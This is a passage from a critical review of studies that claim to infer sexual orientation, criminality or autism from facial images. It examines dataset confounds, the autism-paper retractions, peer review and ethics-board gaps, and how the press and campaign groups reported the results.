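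The correction fixes the vocabulary but keeps the doubtful inference. Safra and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract saying they used the scores as "a proxy of social trust in history". They also wrote that the new results support a link between wealth and social trust. Neither claim follows from a change in how trustworthy painted faces look.

Spanton and Guest also call the model "a direct example of physiognomy", and they print a low-scoring portrait beside drawings from a 1902 guide to reading character. The criticism is fair where the researchers infer people's attitudes from their faces, but less fair to the model itself. Physiognomists claimed to find character in the face, while the model estimates the impression a face makes, mainly from its expression. Spanton and Guest reply that a program which reproduces people's prejudices about faces still makes those prejudices systematic.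 They also warn that a model trained only on white avatars might treat other faces unfairly. That is a reasonable concern about later uses of the software, but it isn't evidence against the trend in the portraits.

### A dataset of children's photographs

The autism papers trace back to a dataset that Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, posted in 2019 on Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning. He downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children and labelled half the children autistic and half not autistic. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a report from late 2025, at least 90 publications cite some version of this dataset.

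The labels record where Piosenka found each picture, not whether the child had been diagnosed with autism. In *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning*, Beary, Hadsell and colleagues (2020) state that the children are only "presumed" to be autistic or healthy and that nobody had checked. A photograph on a website about autism might show an autistic child's brother or a child model.

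Beary and colleagues nevertheless trained a network on 3,014 of the images and reported an accuracy of 94.6%, or 265 of the 280 test pictures. They concluded that a picture alone is enough to diagnose autism effectively. They also disclosed a plain case of leakage, in which some pictures appeared in both the training and the test data, and said this was "likely improving overall accuracy". Yet they hoped that cleaning the data, including removing the duplicates, would raise accuracy to about 95%.

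Even if the 94.6% accuracy figure were sound, the network would not be a good screening test. The World Health Organization estimates that about one child in 100 is autistic. Among 10,000 children, a test that classified 94.6% of each group correctly would flag about 95 of the 100 autistic children and about 535 of the 9,900 others. Only about 15% of the flagged children would be autistic.

### How the sources could give the answer away

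The two halves of the dataset came from different sources. Tim Kersjes, who handles research integrity cases at the publisher Springer Nature, says that Piosenka took one set of images from websites related to autism and the comparison set from across the internet. Hashemi and Hall's mugshot study had the same fault. Families posting snapshots to a Facebook group and photographers supplying pictures to commercial websites use different cameras, lighting and image sizes. *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children*, a 2021 paper that used the dataset, describes the dataset's pictures as uneven in quality, size and alignment.

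Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at the University of Oxford, told The Transmitter that this variation would make real facial differences "much harder to detect". She is right if the variation is unrelated to the labels. If it differs between the two halves of the dataset, it makes the pictures easier to sort for reasons unrelated to autism. Her point therefore makes accuracies of around 95% more suspicious.

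The children's sex may also help a model predict which children are labelled autistic. *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism*, a 2022 paper, gives a ratio of boys to girls of about three to one in the autistic half of the dataset and one to one in the other half. With those ratios, labelling every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would be right 62.5% of the time. But Alam, Elsheikh and colleagues (2024), in *Innovative Strategies for Early Autism Diagnosis*, give a ratio of three to one for the whole dataset. Resolving the discrepancy would require counting the children.

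Alam and colleagues also tried a second collection, made from YouTube videos. Networks trained and tested on the same collection reached 95% on the Kaggle pictures and 96% on the YouTube ones. A network trained on Kaggle pictures reached only about 80% on YouTube pictures, even after the researchers retrained it on some of them. This suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the Kaggle collection.

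The remaining 80% isn't good evidence of a facial sign either. The test had only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points each way. The second collection also had the same fault as the first, because the pictures of autistic children came from videos of repetitive movements and from clips posted by therapists or specialised institutions, while the pictures of the other children came from videos of kindergarten activities.

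A study can collect its pictures more ethically and still have this fault. *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, another 2021 paper, used pictures of autistic children from a rehabilitation centre in China, with their families' consent. The comparison pictures came from kindergartens and primary schools, so the source of each picture still matched its label.

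*Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images* (October 2026) has a better design. With the parents' consent, researchers made their own recordings of the children, using the same phone model and protocol throughout. But the study had only 92 children, and boys made up 81% of the autistic group and 55% of the other group. If the groups were equal in size, guessing autism from sex alone would be right about 63% of the time.

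Autism could still be linked to facial shape. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia considers the idea a legitimate subject of study, because the face and brain develop at about the same time before birth. She told The Transmitter that testing it would take a large, tightly controlled set of pictures, taken with consent, of children with and without a confirmed diagnosis. She and Bishop say that faces can't be used to diagnose autism, which clinicians identify from behaviour.

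### Consent and the retractions

When a Kaggle user objected to the dataset, Piosenka replied that the pictures were already public and that he was trying to help autistic children. Alvares answers that putting a picture online doesn't mean agreeing to its use in research. A parent who shares a photograph with a support group has not agreed to let strangers publish it with a medical label that may be wrong.

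By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing pseudonymous blog post, describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 images. Two copies disappeared from Kaggle only after The Transmitter contacted Piosenka and Google.

Springer Nature came across the problem in autumn 2025 through two papers that used Piosenka's photographs. Its staff were about to investigate one when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, alerted them to the other. He had noticed "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. The publisher then searched its catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It decided to remove 37 of them, leaving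 only the retraction note and details such as the title and authors. Kersjes explained that the data were unreliable and that the images had been collected without ethical approval or consent.

By March 2026, nearly all of the 38 retractions were complete, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had put expressions of concern, which are formal warnings to readers, on 25 articles. Dozens of papers from other publishers had no notice.

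Three more retractions followed. Frontiers in Psychology's *Retraction* (2026) is dated 4 May. Frontiers in Robotics and AI's *Retraction* (2026), dated 15 May, withdrew the paper on robot therapy. In August, Healthcare Technology Letters' *RETRACTION* (2026) withdrew a comparison of networks for detecting autism. The editors in all three cases cited unverified diagnoses and missing consent. These reasons were sufficient, but the editors did not cite the mismatch between the sources, so a researcher who fixed only those two problems could still repeat the Chinese study's mistake.

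Many authors disagreed with the decisions. In PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025) of a paper on the emotions of autistic children, the editors report that the authors said they had used the Kaggle data in good faith and followed standard practice in computer science. The number of similar papers suggests that the practice was common, but Beary and colleagues had disclosed in their 2020 paper that the labels were unverified.

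This line of work has continued since the retractions. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience*, June 2026) reports 96.2% accuracy on a Kaggle dataset of 2,936 children's faces, 1,468 in each group. The 2021 paper gives exactly the same counts for Piosenka's collection, so the dataset is almost certainly the same one. Kaur and colleagues' method begins by counting the directions of edges in each picture. Bowyer and colleagues used the same first step in a deliberately simple classifier, which they built to show how little high accuracy can mean.

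### Which faults are new?

The autism papers have the same main fault as the studies of criminality, which is that images with different labels come from different sources. The autism labels are even weaker, because a mugshot at least records an arrest. The autism papers also differ in using children's pictures and in how many of them depend on one flawed dataset. The two replications of the Stanford study added evidence because each team collected its own photographs. Ninety papers that use the same pictures can all report high accuracy because they share a confound, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

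Like the older personality research, the portrait study confuses how a face strikes people with what the person is like. It also adds a new fault by drawing conclusions about the history of a whole society from individual faces, relying on two trends that happened to rise together. The autism networks' accuracy was too high to be believable, whereas the portrait model's agreement with human judges was too low to support the study's historical claims.

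## How did journals, reviewers and ethics boards handle these papers?

Wang and Kosinski's paper went through more checks before the press reported it than the best-known criminality papers did. Kosinski and Wang write in their Author Note that more than a dozen experts in sexuality, psychology and artificial intelligence read the manuscript before its formal peer review, and that Stanford's ethics board approved the research. Wu and Zhang posted their paper online without any review. Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software for recognising criminals before any publisher had accepted the paper about it. Hashemi and Hall's paper passed a journal's review, but they later retracted it. No editor publicly gave a scientific fault as the reason for a decision in any of these four cases.

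### The second look at the Stanford study

The Journal of Personality and Social Psychology had already accepted the paper when the press reported on it in September 2017. Two gay rights groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, claimed that it had not been peer reviewed, an error that Inside Higher Ed corrected. Soon afterwards Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, confirmed in The Outline's *That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review* that the journal was looking at the paper again. He gave no details, and Vice's *Study That Claimed AI Could Determine a Person’s Sexuality* reported that the reason for the review was unclear.

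The American Psychological Association, which owns the journal, carried out the review. A spokesperson said in KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* that the association was checking documents from the researchers to confirm the Stanford board's vetting of the study, an extra step it took because the photographs were sensitive. Inside Higher Ed reported concerns about the copyright in publicly available photographs and about how the Stanford board had assessed the project. Kitayama had suggested that the findings would take "some weeks", but the association finished by the middle of the month and cleared the paper.

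The association's second review covered copyright and another body's approval. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone re-examined the labels, the photographs or the claim about hormones. KQED later edited its story to specify what the association had reviewed, which was useful because a headline with the words "cleared for publication" could easily suggest that someone had checked the findings again.

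Some people saw the extra review as a threat to academic freedom because it followed a public outcry. John K. Wilson, a scholar of academic freedom, told Inside Higher Ed that criticism doesn't threaten that freedom unless a university's administration investigates or punishes a researcher, and Stanford did neither. A dean at its business school defended publication as a way to let other academics scrutinise the work. Still, it is somewhat unsatisfactory for a journal to recheck ethics approval only after protests. If sensitive photographs justify an extra check, the journal should do it before accepting the paper.

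### What an ethics board checks

At American universities, an institutional review board, or IRB, protects the people researchers study. Wang and Kosinski noted the Stanford board's approval on the cover page of their preprint, and Kosinski also cited it on Twitter in an exchange about whether the study was justified. In *The study has been approved by the IRB* (2017), the PERVADE team argued that citing approval this way misunderstands what it means.

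Under federal rules, a board should weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits and ignore the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. The main fear about the Stanford study was of such an effect, that a hostile government might use similar software on people who had never been part of the study. Stanford has not published the application, so the PERVADE team could only guess at the board's reasoning. They guessed that the board had found no added risk to people who had already put their pictures and orientation on a dating site. That seems roughly right, though there was some risk, since the researchers showed the faces to paid strangers and asked them to guess who was gay.

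An ethics board also isn't well placed to catch bad science. The rules mention sound research design, but as a way to keep risks to participants low. A confound doesn't hurt anyone in the photographs, so a board has little reason to look for one.

Protecting participants can make the science harder to check. The Stanford board permitted the authors to post anonymised data, but anonymising the data meant leaving out the facial landmarks needed to check the evidence on face shape.

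A broader review might have led to some practical changes. Philip Cohen, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that the topic was not off-limits, but the authors should have stated in the paper that they would not help anyone identify people without their consent. The PERVADE team credited Kosinski for not releasing the trained classifier.

The same journal published Dawei Wang's replication in 2022, although the replication was less favourable than the original. In the dissertation, Wang thanks Kosinski among the editors and reviewers of several papers, but this does not show that Kosinski reviewed the replication.

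### A preprint without reviewers

Wu and Zhang posted their paper on a preprint server in November 2016. Critics on the internet then did the job that reviewers would normally have done in private. Wu and Zhang later wrote that they had meant the paper only for academic discussion and that the media attention was "a total surprise".

Much of what critics found was easy to see. They noticed, for example, that some men in the sample pictures wore white-collared shirts and others didn't, which a network could have used to classify them. Wu and Zhang answered that they had trained the network on the face alone, and hadn't mentioned this because it was standard practice. If a reviewer had asked, that detail would have been in the paper. Wu and Zhang also agreed that they should have put "criminality" in quotation marks and warned readers about possible biases in the data, in addition to their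 larger concessions about convictions and social status.

Another problem is that Wu and Zhang describe nearly half of the 1,856 men as convicted criminals in their abstract. The criminal group had 730 men, or 39%, and the photographs of 330 of them came from notices for wanted suspects, which don't record convictions. A reviewer who compared the abstract with the description of the data could have asked how many of the men had been convicted.

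One advantage of the lack of review was that anyone could read the full paper and look for faults. Wu and Zhang's reply now comes before the original, so readers of that version see the concessions first. But they left the old abstract below it, including the claim that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces.

### Harrisburg University's announcement

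In early May 2020, Harrisburg University announced that its researchers had built software to predict whether someone is a criminal from a picture of their face. Business Insider's *Researchers said their 'unbiased' facial recognition could identify potential future criminals* (2020) named them as professors Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian and doctoral student Jonathan Korn, who had served in the New York police. The university promised 80% accuracy "with no racial bias" and said the software would help police prevent crime.

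People on Twitter ridiculed the announcement. The university deleted its tweet and then the press release, as Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising ‘Bias-Free’ Criminal Detecting Algorithm* reported. Ashby told Vice the release would stay down until the team had drafted a version with enough detail to "address the concerns raised". The university said it had acted at the request of the faculty involved, who were updating the paper.

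The release later reappeared online. According to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, it was identical to the original release, and Ashby declined to explain how the paper had changed. The university also said that the paper, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*, would appear in a book series from the publisher Springer.

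A group of researchers calling themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology responded with an open letter to Springer. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* reported their three demands: that Springer withdraw its offer of publication and explain how it had evaluated the paper, that it condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and that all publishers refuse similar studies. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when VentureBeat covered it and later had over 2,000, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

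Springer's answers came in stages, and the order of events matters because many readers assumed that the letter had stopped the paper:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Springer's series editor decides to reject the paper |
| 22 June | Springer officially tells the authors; the coalition's letter carries the same date |
| 23 June | Springer says on Twitter that it will not publish the paper |
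| 25 June | Springer states that "at no time was this accepted for publication" |

In the last of these statements, which VentureBeat printed, Springer said the authors had submitted the paper to a forthcoming conference whose proceedings it was going to publish. If the dates are right, the editor rejected the paper six days before the date on the letter, so the letter can't have caused the rejection. The ridicule in May may have contributed to it. Springer is the only source for the dates, because it kept the details of the review confidential.

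The signatories had asked Springer to withdraw an offer of publication that Springer says it never made. They had reason to believe there was an offer, since the university had announced the publication. Springer's statement refers to a rejection of the "final paper", so the authors may have passed an earlier stage and assumed the paper would be published. Neither they nor the university has explained the discrepancy.

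The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the research. *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) reports that the university and one of the paper's co-authors refused MIT Technology Review's request for a copy. It is therefore unclear where the photographs came from, what the label "criminal" recorded or what the authors meant by "no racial bias".

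They may have meant that the software made mistakes equally often for each race. That would be weak assurance if the records used to count mistakes were themselves biased. Suppose police in some city arrest innocent Black people more often than innocent white people, and a classifier learns to reproduce the arrest records perfectly. Its error rate measured against those records would be zero for both groups, but it would still label innocent Black people as criminals more often. The coalition's letter made a similar objection to criminal justice data, and nobody can answer it by reporting accuracy against the same data.

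### Should publishers refuse the whole topic?

The coalition was more concerned with publishers in general than with this one paper. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it". The signatories said they would keep pressing their second and third demands after Springer rejected the paper.

The third demand is the hardest to put into practice, because an editor would have to decide which studies are "similar". A strict ban on the subject could have kept out two papers that strengthen the case against reading criminality from faces. Bowyer and colleagues trained a classifier to label mugshots "criminal" to show that such results are worthless, and Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on mugshots and found evidence that defendants' appearance influences judges. A rule about study design would do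 less damage. Bowyer and colleagues propose rejecting studies in which the images for each label come from a different source. That rule would have stopped the two well-known criminality papers over a flaw the researchers could understand and try to fix. It wouldn't satisfy the coalition, which considers the category of criminality itself racially biased and would object to a well-designed study too.

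*Automating Ambiguity* argues that Springer carried on as before, citing 531 papers with "emotion detection" in the title and 151 with "crime detection" that Springer published in about the first nine months of 2021. These counts are poor evidence about research that infers criminality from faces, because a paper on spotting burglaries in security footage would also count as crime detection. *Automating Ambiguity* argues more convincingly that retractions are rare and usually take a great deal of apparently unpaid work by outsiders, often junior researchers in insecure posts or researchers of colour. The autism retractions are a partial exception, since Springer Nature's own staff did much of the work.

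### A retraction that left the result alone

Hashemi and Hall's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal whose publisher Bowyer and colleagues call well regarded. Bowyer and colleagues submitted their critique in June 2020. While it was under review, one of the original paper's two authors told them that the pair had agreed with the journal to retract it.

The only reason given in the retraction notice is that Hashemi and Hall had not sought approval from an ethics committee. This is a proper reason to withdraw a paper, since the people in the mugshots, some of them children, had no say in being used as examples of criminal faces. But the notice does not address the claim of 97% accuracy or the problem of the mismatched image sources behind it.

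If the researchers had applied for approval, an ethics board that considered only the risk to the people in the mugshots might well have agreed to the study, because the images came from a government collection distributed for research. Approval would have removed the notice's only objection without making the experiment any better.

Withdrawing a paper over consent when its results are also wrong can mislead people. Someone who reads only the notice may conclude that the software works and that the authors merely lacked permission to build it, which is more alarming than the truth. A second team could get approval, download the same pictures and report 97% again. The notice also gives anyone who has cited the original figure no reason to doubt it.

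Whether a study had consent also says little about how informative it is. Leuner and Dawei Wang both took their photographs from dating profiles, as the original Stanford study had. If journals removed every study of faces done without the consent of the people pictured, they would lose both replications, including the tests of colour, background and head angle that did most to clarify the original result. Such a rule may still be justified to protect the people in the photographs, but we would know less about these classifiers.

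The Transmitter reported that Springer Nature cited both unreliable data and missing consent in the autism case. Editors may often prefer to cite missing approval because it is easy to establish, whereas authors can argue for months about whether a confound affected their result. That would explain the wording of Hashemi and Hall's notice, though there is no evidence about the discussions behind it.

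### What could reviewers have caught?

The worst fault in Hashemi and Hall's paper was that its images came from different sources. The authors mentioned this in the text that the reviewers read but played down its effect, and a reviewer only had to ask how they knew the effect was slight.

Reviewers who worked in computer vision should have considered that a classifier might be detecting which dataset an image came from instead of the trait, since this problem was well known. Bowyer and colleagues recall that about ten years earlier, a well-known paper by Torralba and Efros had shown that ordinary classifiers could often identify a picture's source dataset.

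Reviewers could have made two other checks in a few minutes. One was to compare the number of mugshots Hashemi and Hall said they had obtained, 8,401, with the much smaller total on the collection's web page. The other was to search the collection's guide for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty". Bowyer and colleagues did this and found none of these words. A reviewer who had done the same might have asked what justified the label "criminal".

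The Stanford paper's reviewers had a harder job, because its authors had tried to deal with confounds. Greggor Mattson, the sociologist who disputed the hormone theory's standing, complained in The Outline that the reviewers had let the authors "ignore 50 years of sociological and feminist evidence". More sociological advice would probably have improved the discussion of what the labels meant, but the most useful missing checks were technical. With the pictures they already had, the authors could have covered the face and tested what was left, as Dawei Wang later did, or measured whether gay and straight men held the camera at different heights.

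Reviewers could also have objected to the wording. According to KQED, the preprint circulating after the journal accepted the paper still claimed "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory, though the journal may have approved a different version. The PERVADE team pointed out that the researchers had done no biochemical or embryological work. An editor could have cut the claim without asking for new experiments or changing the paper's main finding.

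Some faults aren't visible in a paper's text, such as the leakage in the civil war studies or the mismatched counts described in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. If the posted files resemble the ones the authors used, a journal that had someone run the code before publication might have found the mismatch while it was still easy to explain.

### Changes to the review process

Machine-learning conferences have since asked authors to consider the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to address their work's effects on society and disclose financial conflicts of interest, and the next year it introduced a checklist for authors. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyzes the statements that authors wrote under the 2020 rule. It can show how seriously authors took the requirement, but not whether the requirement kept out badly designed studies.

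Requiring a statement about consequences would probably have made little difference to the four papers. Wang and Kosinski had already discussed the dangers of their work at length and gave them as a reason to publish. Hashemi and Hall had written that the social implications of their study "require more scrutiny" and that practical applications called for caution. Both papers could have met such a requirement with their existing text. None of the four appeared at NeurIPS, so its rules would not have applied to them.

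Stanford has tried to fill the gap that federal rules leave in ethics boards' work. In 2021 Michael Bernstein and colleagues described its Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel considers how a proposed AI project could affect society before the researchers receive their grant. Such a panel could have raised the misuse of software for detecting gay people, which the IRB was not supposed to consider. But it reviews proposals rather than finished papers, so it can't catch claims that the results don't support.

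Reporting checklists are better suited to the scientific faults. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which authors must justify each step that could cause leakage, such as how they separated the training data from the test data. For studies of faces, authors could report on a similar form where the pictures for each label came from, who assigned the labels and how the model did on pictures from a new source. But a form works only if someone acts on the answers. Hashemi and Hall's manuscript already said where the pictures for each label came from, and that would have been enough reason to send the paper back.

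Recent events at Frontiers give little reason to think that the lesson has spread. A month after two of its journals retracted autism papers, a third published the one by Kaur and colleagues, which almost certainly uses Piosenka's photographs. A reviewer could have recognised the dataset by comparing the number of pictures with the counts in earlier papers.

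## How did the press, campaign groups and the authors present the results?

Most people who knew of the Stanford study had heard about it in the news, months before the journal printed it. Journalists reported that a computer could identify gay people, and within a day or so two leading American gay rights groups said that no technology could. Neither claim matched the data, and the authors' wording added to the confusion.

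### September 2017

Wang and Kosinski posted their manuscript in the week of 4 September, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facial Recognition Is Getting Incredibly Powerful* (2017). The first news report was The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*. KQED dates it to 9 September, the date of the print issue, but it must have been online by Thursday the 7th, when The Guardian followed with a story. According to the dates in Gschrey's *Gay Composite Portraits*, The Telegraph published a story on Friday the 8th, and The Guardian published a second one that day, about the criticism.

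The Economist was careful in most respects. It explained that the 91% accuracy applied only when one of the two men was known to be gay, reported that only 47 of the 100 men ranked most likely to be gay were gay, and warned that accuracy would be much lower outside the lab. But it also concluded that the researchers had shown it was "possible" for software to reliably tell gay people from straight people, and the figures in the same article don't support that conclusion.

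That Friday, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, which monitors how the media portray LGBTQ people, issued a joint statement. *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study* (Towle, 2017) reprinted much of it. Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science". Jim Halloran of GLAAD said that "technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". He said the software had only recognised a pattern in a small subset of openly gay white people on dating sites who look similar.

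Halloran's second point is much better than the first and comes close to what the study showed, although the AUC covers all the gay and straight people in the test, not just a small group who look alike. The groups were also right that the study included only white people.

The campaign groups were wrong about whether the study had been peer reviewed. They also took 81% accuracy to mean that the software would label nearly 20% of straight men as gay. The 81% was an AUC of .81, which corresponds to about 27% if the error rates for gay and straight men are equal. Kosinski and Wang missed the mistake and replied that the groups' interpretation was what they had reported. The groups also attributed to the research a sentence about accuracy outside the lab that is almost identical to one in The Economist.

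Some editors immediately sided with the groups. The online magazine Bustle changed Thorpe's story, *AI claims to be able to tell your sexual orientation*, "to reflect GLAAD and HRC's guidelines", according to a note at the top. The original story contained an overstatement, but the correction introduced another by quoting Halloran's claim that technology cannot identify orientation.

By Monday 11 September, Kosinski and Wang had published an angry reply, which The Advocate covered in *'Gaydar' AI Researchers Accuse HRC, GLAAD of 'Smear Campaign'*. They accepted that their findings could be wrong, but said that only data and replication could show this, not "well-meaning lawyers and communication officers lacking scientific training" (quoted in the BBC's *Row over AI that 'identifies gay faces'*).

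Whether a criticism is right doesn't depend on the critic's training. In the same BBC article, Benedict Jones, who ran the Face Research Lab at the University of Glasgow, said the differences might come from how gay and straight people choose to portray themselves. A replication that also uses photographs from dating sites doesn't settle whether he is right.

Kosinski and Wang also accused the groups of contradicting themselves by saying both that the technology couldn't work and that a brutal regime might use it. The two claims are compatible, because a regime can act on a tool that doesn't work. Johnson had warned about people whom such a regime "believed to be gay".

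Alex Bollinger of LGBTQ Nation, a gay commentator, disagreed with the groups and called their joint statement "silly" in a post that the authors' reply linked to. He wrote that this was one study of one sample, and that readers should take "a stance of curiosity instead of judgment" until there were more studies. Later results did differ, with Dawei Wang's AUCs for men well below the original ones. But readers could already see, without those results, that the headlines claimed more than the paper did.

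During the dispute, Kosinski told The New York Times that he had met with campus police because of the number of death threats he was getting.

### What the headlines left out

Each of these headlines skipped a different step between the measurement and the claim:

| Headline | Step skipped | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Vice: a "frightening" AI determines sexuality with 91% accuracy | Reads an AUC as accuracy | How often a gay man outscored a straight man, with five photographs of each |
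| The Guardian: "New AI can guess whether you're gay or straight from a photograph" | Reads dating-site users as everyone | White Americans, nearly all from one dating site |
| The Economist: "What machines can tell from your face" | Reads photographs as faces | Pictures that people had chosen to post |

The wording for Vice comes from the story's web address, which is listed in pzwiki's *Deep Neural Networks can detect sexual orientation from faces*. The Economist's headline is from an editorial that accompanied its report.

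In *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’ could be the start of something*, an article in The Verge, Vincent (2017) blames much of the hype on misrepresentations of the system's accuracy. That is only partly fair to the press, because the paper's own wording encouraged the misreading. It reported that the software, "given a single facial image", distinguished gay men from straight men 81% of the time. Most readers would assume that the software classified one man at a time, but the figure describes a comparison of two men.

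The manuscript's title, "Deep Neural Networks Can Detect Sexual Orientation From Faces", also referred to faces rather than photographs of them. The title of the printed version refers to "facial images". In their Author Note, Kosinski and Wang summarise the main finding as 91% for men and 83% for women, and mention only later that these figures required five pictures per person.

They also deny in the note that they built a "gaydar". They say they showed that existing face-recognition software "inadvertently exposes people's sexual orientation". But to predict orientation from the numbers VGG-Face produces, they had to train a second model on photographs labelled gay and straight.

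Many reporters explained the test properly under headlines that did not reflect it. PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence that can tell if you’re gay is ‘dangerous and flawed’* (2017) correctly describes the comparison of two photographs, then links to the site's earlier story, which was headlined with the claim that AI could now work out whether "you're gay or straight". Vincent writes that, based on this work alone, AI can't tell from a photo whether someone is gay, but the article's headline refers to the "invention" of AI gaydar. Cliff Kuang of The New York Times, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Can A.I. be taught to explain itself* (2017), called that article carefully reported and its headline "scorching".

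Some mistakes were in the articles themselves. The Advocate didn't mention that the accuracy figures referred to pairs of faces, and it gave the result for women as 74% instead of 71%. The study's 74% was for men's Facebook pictures. KQED described the pairs correctly but told readers that the software had looked for correlations with nose length and jaw width. The numbers that VGG-Face produces don't correspond to named features like these.

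In *God, goons, gays*, published on 11 September, Gelman (2017) described the result more calmly and accurately than the headlines did. He wrote that, given samples from two different populations and a large number of cases, one should be able to train an algorithm to tell them apart with some accuracy.

### Intelligence, politics and crime

In interviews, Kosinski also discussed traits other than sexual orientation. The Economist reported his view that, with the right data, similar systems "might" learn to spot intelligence or political views. He was more definite with The Guardian. According to The Week's *Stanford professor predicts futuristic face scans*, he said that software would be able to tell from photographs of people "whether they have high IQs, whether they are predisposed to criminal behavior", and many other personal details.

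The 2017 study had no data on politics, crime or intelligence. Kosinski's prediction about politics has held up best, since his later work found an AUC of .72 with profile pictures and a weaker signal in the laboratory. The two best-known studies of crime offer almost no support for his prediction about it. Guenzel and colleagues reported that the personality scores in the 2025 study of business graduates were only weakly correlated with cognitive measures such as test scores. This is a weak test of the claim about intelligence because the scores were not designed to measure it.

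Success in detecting one trait from images is also weak evidence that other traits can be detected. On a dating site, gay and straight men choose their pictures for different audiences, which gives a classifier something to detect, but people with high and low IQs have no such built-in difference in audience.

Kosinski told Vincent that he had been taught that faces could contain no information about intimate traits, because physiognomy was a pseudoscience. He objected that physiognomists' lack of evidence "doesn't mean that this stuff is not real", which is true but leaves the question open. In the Author Note, he and Wang go further and write that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that character shows to some extent in the face. They cite studies in which people judged traits from faces better than chance. Many of those studies used pictures that people had chosen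 themselves, so the same objection applies to them as to the classifier.

### "AI can't tell if you're gay"

In the title of his response to the study, the sociologist Greggor Mattson wrote that "AI Can't Tell if You're Gay" but that it can tell if you're "a Walking Stereotype". Howard, writing for fast.ai that September, argued that the research supported neither the paper's main conclusion nor the first half of Mattson's title. He called it "irresponsible" to claim that AI can't tell, because the paper gave at least some sign that it might, and any government could copy the method cheaply.

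Howard thought the data supported a weaker claim, that in some situations neural networks can distinguish some photos of gay dating-site users from some photos of straight ones. This claim avoids all three leaps in the headlines because it omits the 91% figure, covers only dating-site users, and refers to photos.

He also rejected the Stanford paper's argument that VGG-Face concentrates on permanent features. Tom White, a researcher at Victoria University, had shown that the same network could separate happy faces from neutral ones with an AUC of .92, and happy from sad with .96. A model trained on the network's output can therefore use smiles, though White's test doesn't show that the Stanford classifier did so.

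Howard was almost as hard on some critics. He considered "correlation is not causation" a sloppy reply unless the critic proposed another explanation, preferably with evidence. Four months later, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed one, supported by their survey of make-up, glasses and beards.

Much of the dispute comes from the word "tell", which can mean two things. The study showed that AI can do better than chance on dating-site pictures, but gave no evidence that it would nearly always be right about a stranger from their appearance. Supporters could defend the first claim and critics could attack the second while agreeing on every number in the paper.

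### One thesis, two headlines

In 2019, a headline in The Register also contradicted the title of Leuner's replication. He stated in the full title of his thesis that machine-learning models "are capable of predicting sexual orientation" from pictures of faces. The headline began "The infamous AI gaydar study was repeated" and continued "no, code can't tell if you're straight or not just from your face".

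Leuner's title is based on his main classifier, which did better than chance. The Register relied on his blurred pictures, which had no recognisable face but gave results nearly as good. Taken literally, the two statements are compatible, because software could do better than chance with a picture of a face without learning anything from the shape of the face.

But Leuner hadn't shown the second part, because his landmark model did about as well without any colour. He told The Register that the blurred result "doesn't tell us that AI can't be good predictors", and that the landmark model was very unlikely to be using differences in brightness. The Register printed both comments far below the headline they contradict.

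Its article also wrongly reported AUCs as percentages of accuracy and reversed the survey's finding that gay men wore glasses more often than straight men. It quoted Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, who dismissed the thesis as "a nonentity" because its attempt to control for presentation used only three sets of images. That criticism is fair to Leuner's test with posed portraits, but it overlooks his separate tests of facial hair and glasses, which used his main dataset.

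Synced's *New Study Uses Machine Learning to Predict Sexual Orientation* was more even-handed. It noted that differences in brightness might affect the results, and it left open whether biology or presentation explained the results. It also reported that sites such as Reddit received the thesis more warmly because its photographs covered more races and nationalities. That variety is also a possible confound.

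### Has the reporting changed?

These examples can't show how common each mistake was. Gelman and colleagues complained of "breathless media coverage" of gaydar studies, but they did not count the errors in a sample of articles. Any comparison between 2017 and recent years is rough without such counts for both periods.

The study that scored business graduates' personalities from their LinkedIn pictures got a divided reception. In February 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract by Guenzel and colleagues with the comment that the blogger had read the paper and "was impressed". Gizmodo's *We're doing AI phrenology again* compared the study to "debunked 18th-century race science" and added that critics had debunked the algorithms for sexuality and crime too. That second claim is only partly right. Bowyer and colleagues discredited the 97% accuracy that Hashemi and Hall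 reported for crime, but two teams replicated the better-than-chance prediction of sexual orientation, though the explanation for it remains in doubt.

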